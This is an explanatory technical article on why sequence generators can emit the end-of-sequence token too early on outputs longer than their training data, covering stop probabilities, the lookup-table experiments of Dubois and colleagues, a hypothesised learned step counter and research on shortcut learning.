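# Early stopping in sequence generators: how a learned step count can trigger the end-of-sequence token outside the training lengths

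## How does a sequence generator decide when to stop?

A sequence generator is a model that writes its output one token at a time, from left to right, as chatbots and translation systems commonly do. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and the model chooses each one from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The vocabulary also includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which represents no text. The output ends when the model emits this token.

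Early stopping here means that the model emits EOS before the content is complete. (In machine learning, the phrase more often means cutting a training run short to avoid overfitting.) A small literature covers one form, in which the model writes correct tokens up to about the maximum training length and then ends the output, although the task requires more. The suspected cause is a learned rule that ties EOS to the number of steps taken.

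### One token at a time

A sequence generator adds one item at a time to its output until it picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS). At each step, the model processes any input together with everything it has written so far, and computes a score for every item in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one. A decoding procedure then picks the next item. It may draw at random according to the probabilities, or it may always take the most probable item, which is called greedy decoding.

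The generation loop alone determines the length of a sequence, unless engineers cap the number of tokens. In the common design, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token competes directly with content tokens. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) expresses the greedy version of this competition as a margin, the score of EOS minus the highest score of any content token. The model emits content tokens while the margin is zero or negative, and emits EOS at the first step where it is positive. Some other designs signal completion with a separate yes-or-no output.

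The probability of a whole output is a product with one factor per step. For a string $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$p(x) = p(\text{EOS} \mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}).$$

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the EOS factor is the probability that the string is exactly $x$, given that it begins with $x$. This probability should be close to zero after "the" but can be large after a finished sentence.

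### From stop probabilities to lengths

Write $h(t)$ for the stop probability at step $t$: the probability of emitting EOS there, given that the output has not ended before. Let $T$ be the step at which EOS comes, so that an output with $T = t$ contains $t-1$ content tokens. To end at step $t$, a run has to get through every earlier step without EOS and then draw it, which gives

$$P(T=t) = h(t)\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\bigl(1-h(s)\bigr).$$

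If a generator has stop probabilities $h(1)=0.1$, $h(2)=0.5$ and $h(3)=1$, it ends at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. These sum to one because the generator always stops at step 3 if it gets that far. If $h(3)$ were 0.2 instead, the probability of ending at step 3 would fall to 0.09, and the generator would continue past step 3 with probability 0.36.

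Statisticians call $h$ a hazard rate, the chance of dying at a given age for those still alive. Small hazards accumulate over many steps. If the stop probability is 1% at each of a hundred steps where the output should continue, only about 37% of sampled runs get through all hundred. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a 1% chance of EOS never ends the output.

The model computes an EOS probability for each prefix, and $h(t)$ is the average of these probabilities over all prefixes of length $t-1$, weighted by how likely each prefix is. Suppose that in the example above, if the output does not end at once, the first token is "the" or "yes" with equal probability. One model gives EOS a probability of 0.02 after "the" and 0.98 after "yes", and another gives it 0.5 after both. Both have $h(2)=0.5$ and the same length distribution, but only the first model's stopping depends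 on what it has written. We therefore cannot tell from length statistics alone which rule a model follows.

The average is also hard to compute. The number of prefixes grows exponentially with length, and *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing the total probability of all outputs of one fixed length is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof builds a generator that writes out a truth assignment for the formula's $m$ variables, then emits EOS at step $m+1$ if the assignment satisfies the formula and one step later if it does not. The probability that this generator ends at step $m+1$ therefore gives the number of solutions. In practice, one can sample outputs and count how many end at a given step.

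### Why there is an EOS token at all

Early probabilistic sequence models had no end-of-sequence token. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) report that the standard presentations of the hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence as the visible output of a chain of hidden states, left the token out, as did most of the speech research that followed. They credit language researchers of the late 1990s with insisting on it, and point to Michael Collins's 1999 doctoral thesis on parsing.

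Collins objected that without an end symbol, the probabilities of all strings sum to more than 1. Infante Lopez (2005) gives Collins's example in an appendix, in which the alphabet has two letters, a and b, each with probability 0.5 at every step. The strings "a" and "b" then have probability 0.5 each, and "aa" and "bb" have 0.25 each. These four already total 1.5, before counting "ab", "ba" and every longer string. Such a model defines a proper distribution over the strings of any one length, but not over strings of all lengths together, and it gives the empty string no probability.

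The fix is to have the model generate the ending too. If a STOP symbol has probability 0.5 and each of the two letters has probability 0.25, a particular string of $n$ letters has probability $0.25^n \times 0.5$. There are $2^n$ such strings, so their total probability is $0.5^n \times 0.5$, which sums to exactly one over all $n$ from zero upwards. Collins acknowledged that the correction might hardly matter in speech recognition, where strings are long, but it mattered a good deal in his parser, which typically generated sequences of zero, one or two items. He also saw that a model which conditions on earlier words could learn where strings end, so that STOP would almost never follow "the".

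Infante Lopez thinks the justification is incomplete, because a model can contain a STOP symbol and still enter a loop that never reaches it. His counterexample assigns half of the probability to an endless sequence. He adds that Collins's models don't have this problem, because a Markov model estimated from strings that all end in STOP gives a consistent distribution over finite strings.

Du and colleagues state that, in general, sampling ends with probability one exactly when some $h(t)$ equals 1 or the sum of all the $h(t)$ is infinite. They give a toy network whose hidden state is the step number and whose stop probability is $1/(e^t+1)$. This probability is always positive but shrinks so fast that sampling ends only about 70% of the time. A stop probability of $1/(t+1)$ shrinks slowly enough that sampling ends with probability one. They also prove that Transformers of fixed depth and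 recurrent networks with bounded activations (both described below) always meet the condition, because their internal vectors stay within a bounded region, which keeps the EOS probability above some positive floor. The guarantee doesn't extend to greedy decoding, since EOS can stay above a low floor without ever being the most likely token, nor does it ensure under either method that the output ends in the right place.

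### What training teaches about stopping

A sequence generator has to learn where to stop from its training data. Developers append an end-of-sequence (EOS) token to each training example. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes the usual training method, which combines cross-entropy loss with teacher forcing. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens rather than from its own output. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, summed over the example. Dräger points out that EOS has no loss term of its own and is trained like any other token.

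Some algebra shows what this amounts to. Let $e_t$ be the probability of EOS at step $t$ after the true prefix, and let $q_t$ be the probability of the correct content token at that step among content tokens alone. The model's probability for the correct token is then $(1-e_t)\,q_t$, and the loss on an example with $n$ content tokens splits into

$$-\log e_{n+1} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log(1-e_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q_t .$$

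The last sum concerns content, and the terms before it concern stopping. For a string of length $n$, those terms supply $n$ signals against stopping and one signal to stop, at step $n+1$. A thousand strings with an average length of ten therefore supply ten thousand signals against stopping and one thousand in favour. With a softmax, each signal against stopping lowers the EOS score in proportion to $e_t$, and each signal to stop raises it in proportion to $1-e_{n+1}$, so the corrections shrink as the model learns when to stop on the training strings.

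This loss depends only on the probabilities, so any rule that produces the right timing on the training strings scores equally well, whether it uses the content or a step counter (an internal quantity that tracks how many tokens the model has produced). The loss also has no term for steps beyond the end of the longest training example, so the model's behavior there is extrapolation.

### The networks

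Most experiments on early stopping use one of two architectures. A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from step to step. At each step it combines the old state with the newest token to get a new state, and computes the vocabulary scores from the new state. Plain recurrent networks have trouble holding information over many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell with learned gates that control what enters, stays and leaves. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant with fewer gates.

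An encoder-decoder pairs two networks for tasks that turn one sequence into another, such as translation. The encoder processes the input and the decoder writes the output. Early versions compressed the whole input into one vector. Attention removed that bottleneck by letting the decoder look back at every input position. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the decoder's current state as a query and the encoder's states as keys. A score measures how well the query matches each key, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the encoder's states.

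The Transformer drops the recurrence and relies on attention throughout, including attention from each output position to the earlier ones. Many current large language models keep only the decoder, so that the prompt and the answer form a single sequence. Attention by itself has no sense of order: if two input tokens trade places, their match scores trade places with them and the weighted average stays the same. A positional encoding supplies the missing information. In the absolute form, each position $s$ has its own vector $p_s$, and the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ becomes

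$$\frac{(k_s+p_s)^{\top}(q_t+p_t)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. In the relative form the position vector depends only on the distance $s-t$. An absolute encoding thus hands the network its step number directly, while a recurrent network has to build any count it uses inside its hidden state.

### Testing on longer outputs

Researchers test how a model behaves beyond its training lengths by using a length split, which divides a dataset so that the test outputs are longer than all the training outputs. Newman and colleagues describe a well-known example, the length split of SCAN, a synthetic dataset that maps instructions such as "walk left twice" to sequences of robot actions. The 16,990 training examples have outputs of up to 22 actions, and the 3,920 test examples have outputs of up to 48. Dubois and colleagues train on chains of one to four table look-ups and test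 on chains of five to nine. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still uses this method, with training problems, such as copying and binary addition, of lengths below 20 and test problems of lengths from 20 to 60.

The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every token and the length are correct. It is easy to compute, but it does not separate producing the right content from stopping at the right point, which Newman and colleagues treat as distinct abilities.

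A copying task shows how a learned step count can differ from the intended completion rule, which is to emit EOS once the model has copied the last letter of the input. Suppose that a model learns to copy strings of one to ten letters, with every length in that range in the training data. It follows the rule perfectly on new strings of up to ten letters. Given the twelve letters from a to l, it copies a to j correctly, then omits k and l because it emits EOS at step 11, where every training output that got that far ended. Outputs can also fall short for other reasons, such as a search procedure that favours short strings, but this model decodes greedily and EOS had the highest score. Exact match gives the output a zero, the same score it would give ten random letters.

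## What showed that a decoder can stop early with its content still correct?

Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced the SCAN dataset and its length split in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their best recurrent network on that split, a GRU with attention, got only 20.8% of the longer action sequences right. To tell early stopping from wrong content, they supplied the correct length at test time. Whenever the network chose EOS too soon, they replaced it with the second-ranked action. The GRU's accuracy rose to 60.2%. The accuracy of an LSTM without attention, the best architecture overall in their experiments, rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%.

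Early stopping therefore caused some of the errors, but these networks also made many content errors, meaning wrong tokens before the point where the output should end. Even with the length supplied, the GRU's accuracy fell from about 96% on commands that need 24 actions to about 23% on commands that need 48. Dubois and colleagues found a task on which the content stayed correct at the longer lengths, so early stopping could be observed separately from content errors.

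### The lookup-table task

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, designed a task to test whether a network can chain together skills it has already learned. The task uses lookup tables, each of which assigns an output to each of the eight 3-bit strings (000, 001 and so on up to 111), using every 3-bit string exactly once as an output. There are 8! = 40,320 such tables, and the experimenters pick a few at random. A random table follows no pattern, so the network can only memorise it. Any table's output is a valid input to any other table, so chains can be any length. Once the network has memorised the tables, it only has to work out how to chain them.

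Suppose table t1 turns 000 into 110, and table t2 turns 110 into 100. The correct output for the input "000 t1 t2 ." is then "000 110 100", followed by EOS. The decoder copies the starting string, writes the result after each table, and emits EOS when it reaches the full stop. Liška and colleagues asked for the intermediate results to make the chaining explicit. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) added the copy of the starting string.

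At each step after the first, the decoder needs only the string it has just written and the next table in the input, so its attention should move one position to the right each time. Researchers can compare a model's learned attention with this ideal. The full stop in the input also serves as an explicit signal of completion, because the output is finished when attention reaches it.

According to Dubois and colleagues, Hupkes and colleagues had ended every output after the correct number of steps, so those models could not stop early. Dubois and colleagues thought a general model should be able to end its own output, so they appended EOS to every target and a full stop to every input.

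The researchers used six random tables. The training chains had one to four tables and outputs of two to five content tokens, counting the copied string, so EOS never came later than step 6. For the test chains of five to nine tables, the correct EOS comes at steps 7 to 11. Chains of one to four tables allow 12,432 possible inputs. The researchers held out 3,000 to test the models at familiar lengths and trained on the rest, roughly 10,000, so a shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain failure on slightly longer chains. For each longer length, they drew 5,000 examples at random. About five in six of the possible short inputs have exactly four tables, because longer chains allow more combinations, so most training outputs ended at step 6.

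### An attention mechanism for longer inputs

Dubois and colleagues mainly wanted to improve attention, and they found the stopping problem while doing so. They assumed that a network will fail when its inputs or internal values leave the range covered in training. Ordinary attention runs this risk. It can imitate position-based attention if the encoder stores a running count of the input tokens in its hidden states, but on a longer input that count reaches values that did not occur in training.

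Their alternative, location attention, expresses positions relative to the length of the input. If the $n$ input tokens have numbers from 0 to $n-1$, token $s$ sits at $s/(n-1)$, so that the first token is always at 0 and the last is always at 1. At each output step $t$, the model places a bell curve over this interval and weights each token by the height of the curve there. The centre of the curve is

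$$\mu_t = a_t\,\bar{\alpha}_{t-1} + \frac{b_t}{n-1} + c_t,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}$ is the average position attended at the previous step and $1/(n-1)$ is the distance between neighbouring tokens. The model computes the three weights from the decoder's state. The first and last, $a_t$ and $c_t$, are gates between 0 and 1, and $b_t$ is close to a whole number. A further function keeps the centre approximately between 0 and 1.

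For the lookup task, $a_t=1$, $b_t=1$ and $c_t=0$ move the centre one token to the right. The tokens are a third of the interval apart in the four-token input above and a tenth apart in an input with nine tables. The same three weights move attention by exactly one token in both cases, so nothing in this calculation has to grow with the length of the input.

Location attention doesn't prevent the decoder's hidden state, which also feeds into the EOS score, from tracking how many steps have passed. A model can therefore attend to the right table at any length and still use the step count to decide when to stop.

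All the networks compared were small GRU encoder-decoders with 128 hidden units, and only their attention differed. Three baselines matched queries to keys by content alone. Two others added position, one with the absolute-position formula from the original Transformer and one with the formula from Transformer-XL, a later variant that uses relative distances. The strongest baseline on the basic task was the one Dubois and colleagues call "transformer attention". Despite its name, it is a recurrent network that uses the absolute-position formula. The researchers left tests of full Transformers for future work.

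### Correct tokens and early endings

Both location attention and transformer attention reached 100% exact match at the trained lengths. Adding only three tables to the chain reduced the transformer-attention baseline to 0%. Location attention did substantially better on longer chains over the ten runs, but its score fell too.

To find out why the location model still failed on some outputs, Dubois and colleagues computed prefix accuracy, which checks only the tokens before EOS. This score is lenient because an output that stops early has fewer tokens to get wrong. By this measure the model's outputs were always correct, and its remaining failures came from ending too soon. With seven tables, for instance, the correct output has eight content tokens, and a failed output would give the first six or seven correctly and then EOS. The researchers named this the EOS problem.

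The result is clearer than the one from SCAN, where many outputs were still wrong even when the correct length was supplied. Here the model had memorised the tables and chained them in the right order, and it kept doing so past the length of the longest training output. It made a length error, meaning the output ended in the wrong place but its tokens up to that point were right.

### Harder versions of the task

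Location attention suits the basic task almost perfectly, so Dubois and colleagues also built two harder versions. The first reverses the input, so "000 t1 t2 ." becomes "t2 t1 000 .", but keeps the same target. Attention must start near the end of the input, move leftwards, and then jump to the full stop. The second version inserts up to ten irrelevant tables after the starting string, followed by an exclamation mark. The decoder has to ignore everything before the exclamation mark, and it can find the mark only by its content. For these tasks the researchers used mixed attention, a weighted average of location attention and ordinary content attention whose weights the model sets at each step.

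The mixed attention beat every baseline on both versions, but exact match was at most 40% with one extra table and at most 5% with two. Prefix accuracy showed that with the irrelevant tables, the model's tokens stayed largely correct on longer chains, so most of its failures were length errors. With the reversed input, the tokens stayed correct only slightly beyond the training lengths, and the model also made content errors.

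The attention scores support the same conclusion. Dubois and colleagues measured the squared error between each model's attention and the ideal pattern, averaged over all three versions of the task. For mixed attention, the error was 2.1 at the trained lengths, 2.2 with one extra table and 2.9 with two. For transformer attention, it was 2.8, 3.5 and 6.1. The mixed model was therefore attending to nearly the right places at lengths where its exact match on the harder tasks had collapsed. However, the measure covers only the steps before EOS, so it doesn't show where the model attended when it produced EOS.

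The researchers add that the EOS problem kept recurring in their experiments and was more likely in harder tasks and larger models. The two harder versions support the claim about harder tasks. The claim about larger models is more difficult to assess, since the researchers give no figures by model size and say they never modified the recurrent network during the experiments.

### The inferred counter

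Dubois and colleagues concluded that the decoder probably keeps an internal "counter" that raises the probability of EOS once the output is longer than any training example. This rule never fails on the training data, and they say it could be seen as "metric hacking".

They also stress that the boundary is soft. No training output continued past step 6, so a strict rule would give a stop probability of one by step 7. Their models often wrote a couple more tokens before stopping, though usually too few to finish the output. In one example with eight tables and a noisy start, the mixed model finished and emitted EOS as its attention reached the full stop, so it had evidently learned something of the completion rule too. The EOS score may combine evidence from the step count and the full stop, with the outcome depending on which is stronger, but nobody measured the two contributions separately.

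The evidence for the counter is entirely behavioural. Dubois and colleagues did not search the hidden state for a quantity that tracks the number of steps, or alter one to see whether the position of EOS changed. At least two other mechanisms could produce the same outputs. After six steps, the hidden state might drift into a region it did not reach in training, where EOS scores highest, without representing a count. Attention might also move to the full stop too soon and trigger EOS after a correct prefix, which the attention measure would miss because it leaves out the final step. The experiment gives much stronger support to the weaker claim that the content can stay correct beyond the training lengths while the stopping decision fails. A counter is still a natural guess because the failures begin just past those lengths. Newman and colleagues later examined hidden states directly, comparing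 models trained with and without EOS.

### Does the same thing happen on other tasks?

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a study of how networks combine known operations, offers an early check on how much the EOS problem explains elsewhere. In its task, the model applies string-editing functions such as reversing, repeating and appending. The training examples contain up to eight functions and the test examples at least nine. Exact-match accuracy on the longer examples was 30% for an LSTM, 31% for a convolutional network (which processes a sequence through sliding windows) and 50% for a full Transformer.

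The researchers then counted how many of the wrong outputs were contained in the correct answer, as they would be if the model had only stopped early. These made up 22% of the wrong outputs for the LSTM, 6% for the convolutional network and 8% for the Transformer, or about 15% of all test outputs for the LSTM and about 4% for each of the other two. The researchers concluded that the EOS problem exists but is not the main reason for the low scores. Their count leaves out any output that contained a wrong token and also stopped early, so it may understate how often the models ended too soon. Still, it suggests that early stopping accounts for most failures only when the model has more or less mastered the content, as the location model had with the lookup tables.

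In *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) reran the lookup-table task with GRU encoder-decoders that had to produce EOS themselves, and scored only exact match. A network with relative attention reached a median of 100% over five runs with five, seven and nine tables. They found that predicting EOS was generally not a problem. In their view, a model whose attention suits the task learns to generalise almost perfectly without a separate mechanism for stopping. The result shows that neither the task nor the recurrent decoder makes early stopping inevitable. The details of the model matter a great deal, though, because Dubois and colleagues had tested a relative-attention baseline from the same family, and it was weaker than transformer attention on this task. Length generalisation has also improved in other settings, where *Whither symbols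 in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) attributes substantial gains to specialised positional encodings and meta-learning on formal languages.

The two teams also disagree about why location attention fails. In the rerun by Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, its exact match was 100% with five tables, 9.4% with seven and 0% with nine. They attribute this to brittleness, and suggest that small errors in its soft gates accumulate as the sequence gets longer. Dubois and colleagues had found that the tokens were correct and that the failure was in EOS. The exact-match scores from the rerun don't separate length errors from content errors, so they can't show which explanation is right. The two models also differed. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea removed the GRU that computed the weights in the original design because they found it didn't help, so the models may have failed for different reasons.

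## Why does counting steps look correct on the training data?

A step counter can explain these early endings only if nothing in training taught the model to avoid counting steps. The lookup-table task is simple enough to check this by hand. In this task, the decoder copies a starting string and then writes one result per table.

### Two rules that agree on every training example

Rule A, the completion rule, emits EOS when the input runs out. Rule B adds a cut-off, so it emits EOS when the input runs out or at step 6, whichever comes first. A chain of $k$ tables needs $k+1$ content tokens, so its EOS belongs at step $k+2$. The longest training chains have four tables and end at step 6, so the cut-off never ends a training chain early, and both rules place EOS at the same step throughout the training data.

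| Tables in the chain | Content tokens needed | Completion rule stops at | Cut-off rule stops at | Tokens missing under the cut-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | step 3 | step 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | step 4 | step 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | step 5 | step 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | step 6 | step 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | step 7 | step 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | step 11 | step 6 | 5 |

The two rules make the same decision at every step of every training example. With five tables, the cut-off rule ends the output one token short. If a model follows the cut-off rule but still applies the tables correctly, its exact match is 0% on all chains of five or more tables, and its prefix accuracy is 100%.

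A model that stopped only at step 6 would write too much for chains of one to three tables, so it also needs some signal that the output is complete. But always stopping when it reaches step 6 is consistent with every training example, because no training output continues past that step.

A cut-off at step 6, step 7 or step 50 fits the training data equally well, and so does having no cut-off. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. If trained models tend to learn an early cut-off, that tendency has to come from how they learn. Training on longer chains would only move the problem to a later step, because any finite training set has a longest output, and every output that reaches that length ends there.

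### How much the step number predicts

If a model received only the step number and not the input, its best stop probability at each step would be the number of training outputs that end at that step divided by the number that reach it.

There are eight starting strings and six tables to choose from at each position, so there are $8 \times 6^k$ possible chains of $k$ tables. That makes 48 chains with one table, 288 with two, 1,728 with three and 10,368 with four, or 12,432 in all before the researchers held any out. The stop probabilities are then

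$$
\begin{aligned}
h(3) &= 48/12{,}432 \approx 0.4\%\\
h(4) &= 288/12{,}384 \approx 2.3\%\\
h(5) &= 1{,}728/12{,}096 \approx 14.3\%\\
h(6) &= 10{,}368/10{,}368 = 100\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

Dubois and colleagues took their 3,000 held-out examples from chains of two to four tables, so all 48 one-table chains stayed in the training set. This raises the figure for step 3 to about 0.5%. The other figures stay the same on average if the draw was uniform. With equal numbers of chains at each length, the four probabilities would be 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The last is 100% for any mix of lengths.

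The stopping terms of the cross-entropy loss measure how useful the step number is. A model that gives EOS the same probability at every step does best with about 17%, which gives a stopping loss of about 2.67 per chain (using natural logarithms). Knowing the step number can reduce this loss to 0.53, and knowing exactly when the chain is complete reduces it to zero. The step number alone can therefore remove about 80% of the stopping loss before the model has learned to find the end of the input.

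### A soft cut-off

A strict cut-off at step 6 would not allow the extra tokens that the models of Dubois and colleagues often wrote, but a cut-off that adds up evidence would. Let the stop probability be $1/(1+e^{-z_t})$, which is 50% when $z_t=0$ and rises with $z_t$, and let

$$z_t = -15 + 12\,c_t + 2t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the input has run out and 0 if it has not. The term $12c_t$ is the evidence of completion and $2t$ is the evidence from the step number. The weights are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted such a formula to a trained model.

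This formula gets every training decision right. The hardest cases are a one-table chain that should end at step 3, where $z_t=3$ and the stop probability is 95%, and a four-table chain that should continue at step 5, where $z_t=-5$ and the stop probability is 0.7%. On longer chains, the step number keeps adding evidence while the output is still unfinished:

| Step | $z_t$ if input remains | Stop probability |
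|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 6 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 7 | −1 | 27% |
| 8 | 1 | 73% |
| 9 | 3 | 95% |

If the model is sure which content token comes next, greedy decoding emits EOS once the stop probability exceeds 50%. An unfinished output therefore continues through steps 6 and 7 and ends at step 8 with seven content tokens, two more than the longest training output. Seven tokens are enough for chains of five and six tables, which the model completes and ends correctly. The output for a seven-table chain is one token short, and for a nine-table chain three tokens short. Exact match drops from 100% at six tables to 0% at seven, while prefix accuracy stays at 100%.

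The score would fall more gradually if it were averaged over training runs with slightly different weights, or if a single model sampled its tokens. With the weights above, a model that samples would finish a five-table chain about 95% of the time, a six-table chain 69% of the time and a seven-table chain 19% of the time.

A smaller weight on the step number postpones the failure. With $z_t=-9.5+12c_t+t$, the model still makes every training decision correctly, but does not stop an unfinished output until step 10. That is just long enough to complete eight tables, as one of the models in the experiment did. The training data does not determine which set of weights the model learns.

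### Why training might use the step number at all

If completion already determines every correct stop, it isn't obvious why a network would give the step number any weight. The usual explanation is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the locations instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched the label.

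Position has also been a shortcut in a language task. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT, a Transformer that reads text, to mark the answer to a question within a passage, using only training questions from the SQuAD dataset whose answers were in the first sentence. On the full set of test questions, the model scored 37.48 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. It scored 85.06 when trained on an equal number of randomly chosen questions. When they shuffled the sentences in the biased training passages, so that position no longer indicated where the answer was, the score recovered to 81.90. Position therefore caused the low score, but this was the position of words in the input, and the model did not have to decide how long its output should be.

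#### The first updates

A calculation for the lookup task shows how a step feature gains weight. Suppose a model has a completion feature that switches on when the input has run out and a step feature that switches on from step 6, both of size 1. The stop probability is the same everywhere at the start of training, so each of the 12,432 correct stops contributes equally to the first update. All of them raise the weight on the completion feature, and the 10,368 at step 6 also raise the weight on the step feature, which gains 83% as much. No training example ever lowers the step feature's weight, because the feature is off wherever a training output continues.

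This may not be enough to cause early stopping. The training chains also contain 59,712 steps where the output should continue, and these lower the model's general score for EOS. An unfinished output ends too soon only if the weight on the step feature grows large enough to outweigh this general tendency to continue. The argument also holds only if the network can use the step number more easily than whether the output is complete.

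In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that networks depend more on features that are easier to extract. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They built datasets in which each example mixes two hidden features into a list of 100 numbers, and scaled up one feature to make it more available. When both features were 90% reliable, the networks depended more on the larger one. With enough scaling, they did so even when it was less reliable. The bias grew with network depth and was weak in linear models.

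The step number is plausibly easier for a decoder to use than a signal that the output is complete. To detect completion, the network has to move its attention along the input correctly and recognise the full stop, which it can't do early in training, whereas absolute positional encodings supply the step number from the start. However, Dubois and colleagues used recurrent decoders, which had no such encodings and had to learn both signals. They didn't measure which signal the decoders learned first.

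#### Gradient starvation

Once a network relies on one feature, it may get little training signal to learn another. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) attributes this to cross-entropy loss, under which an example that the network already gets right contributes almost nothing to further updates. If an easy feature is enough to get most examples right, the gradient from those examples shrinks before the network has learned the harder features they contain. The paper illustrates this with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can predict every move in the book by finding the arrows, so it can minimize the training loss without learning chess.

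The paper's proof covers two-class problems with two interacting features, in very wide networks that behave almost like linear models. Under these assumptions, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In one of the experiments, which go beyond the proof, a network classified handwritten digits as low or high. The digits' colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The network's test accuracy was 23.7%, while a network trained on the same digits in grey reached 73.0%, so the digit shapes were learnable, but the first network had come to depend on colour.

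In the lookup task, suppose the step number has already raised the stop probability at step 6 to 99%. Stops at step 6 make up five in six of all stops in training, but their training signal is now only 1% of its maximum. The model then learns about completion mainly from the 2,064 chains with fewer than four tables. The step number can't replace completion in those chains, since it predicts a stop only 14% of the time at step 5, so the model has to learn some signal of completion. But it never has to learn that remaining input should outweigh a high step number, because the two never occur together in training.

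This would explain a model that follows both signals but stops according to the count on long chains. The argument is by analogy, because the proof and experiments concern classifiers, and nobody has tracked the two signals while training a lookup-table decoder. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under that version of the theory, frequency alone would favour completion over the count, since completion accompanies every correct stop and step 6 accompanies only 83% of them. So the explanation again depends on the step number being easier to extract.

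#### Does the weight fade with more training?

Longer training should eventually favour completion over step count, at least in simple models. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed linear classifiers with one feature that always gives the right label and a spurious one that usually does. With unlimited training, gradient descent approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In their simplest dataset, this boundary ignores the spurious feature. The same holds for the two-feature model of the lookup task. Its closest cases, an unfinished output and a finished short one, differ only in completion, so the step feature's share of the weight would fall to zero.

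Training takes extremely long to reach that point. In the first updates, all the examples have about the same loss, and the average update puts some weight on the spurious feature. By the time the classifier fits the data, the gradients are too small to undo this quickly. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious feature's contribution, relative to that of the true one, can fade as slowly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, the contribution left at $t = 1{,}000$ doesn't halve until $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Dubois and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the data with a different optimiser and nonlinear networks, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but a leftover weight on the step number would be unsurprising.

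Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until there were ten for every disagreeing image. The duplicates contained no new information, yet the networks relied more on the added feature. The lookup data have a similar imbalance, with six four-table chains for every three-table chain.

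Even unlimited training may not remove a shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always gave the right label, another was ten times larger and gave it 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the larger number was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the others, and the researchers prove that training can converge to a classifier of this kind. The lookup decoders cannot have memorised their shorter chains in this way, because they also got unseen chains of two to four tables right.

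Theorists still disagree about how general the preference for shortcuts is. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network whose true rule is exclusive-or (the label depends on whether two inputs differ), but whose data also contain a simpler, misleading feature. Under stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random sample of the data, the misleading feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes instead that updates from small random batches favour the correct features and that updates from the whole training set favour shortcuts. The analyses rest on different assumptions, so both may be right in their own settings. Neither gives a reason to expect a step-based cut-off in every sequence generator, which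 fits the mixed results on the lookup task.

### Why held-out chains of the same length cannot reveal the difference

Machine-learning researchers normally detect bad rules by testing a model on examples that they kept out of training. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this test exposes memorisation, because memorised answers don't help with new examples. They also explain that it misses a shortcut if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, because the shortcut then works on both sets.

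All of the held-out chains in the lookup experiment had two to four tables. The completion rule and the cut-off rule stop at the same step on each of them, so either rule would produce the models' perfect score. Holding out more chains of these lengths wouldn't help tell the rules apart, and neither would using the held-out score to choose among trained models, because models that score the same on this test may differ on longer outputs.

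The question-answering experiment shows how large the hidden difference can be. The biased BERT model of Ko and colleagues scored 85.81 F1 on test questions whose answers were in the first sentence, as in training, but only 12.12 on questions with answers elsewhere in the passage. A test set built like the training set would have contained only the first kind of question, so the model would have appeared to read well.

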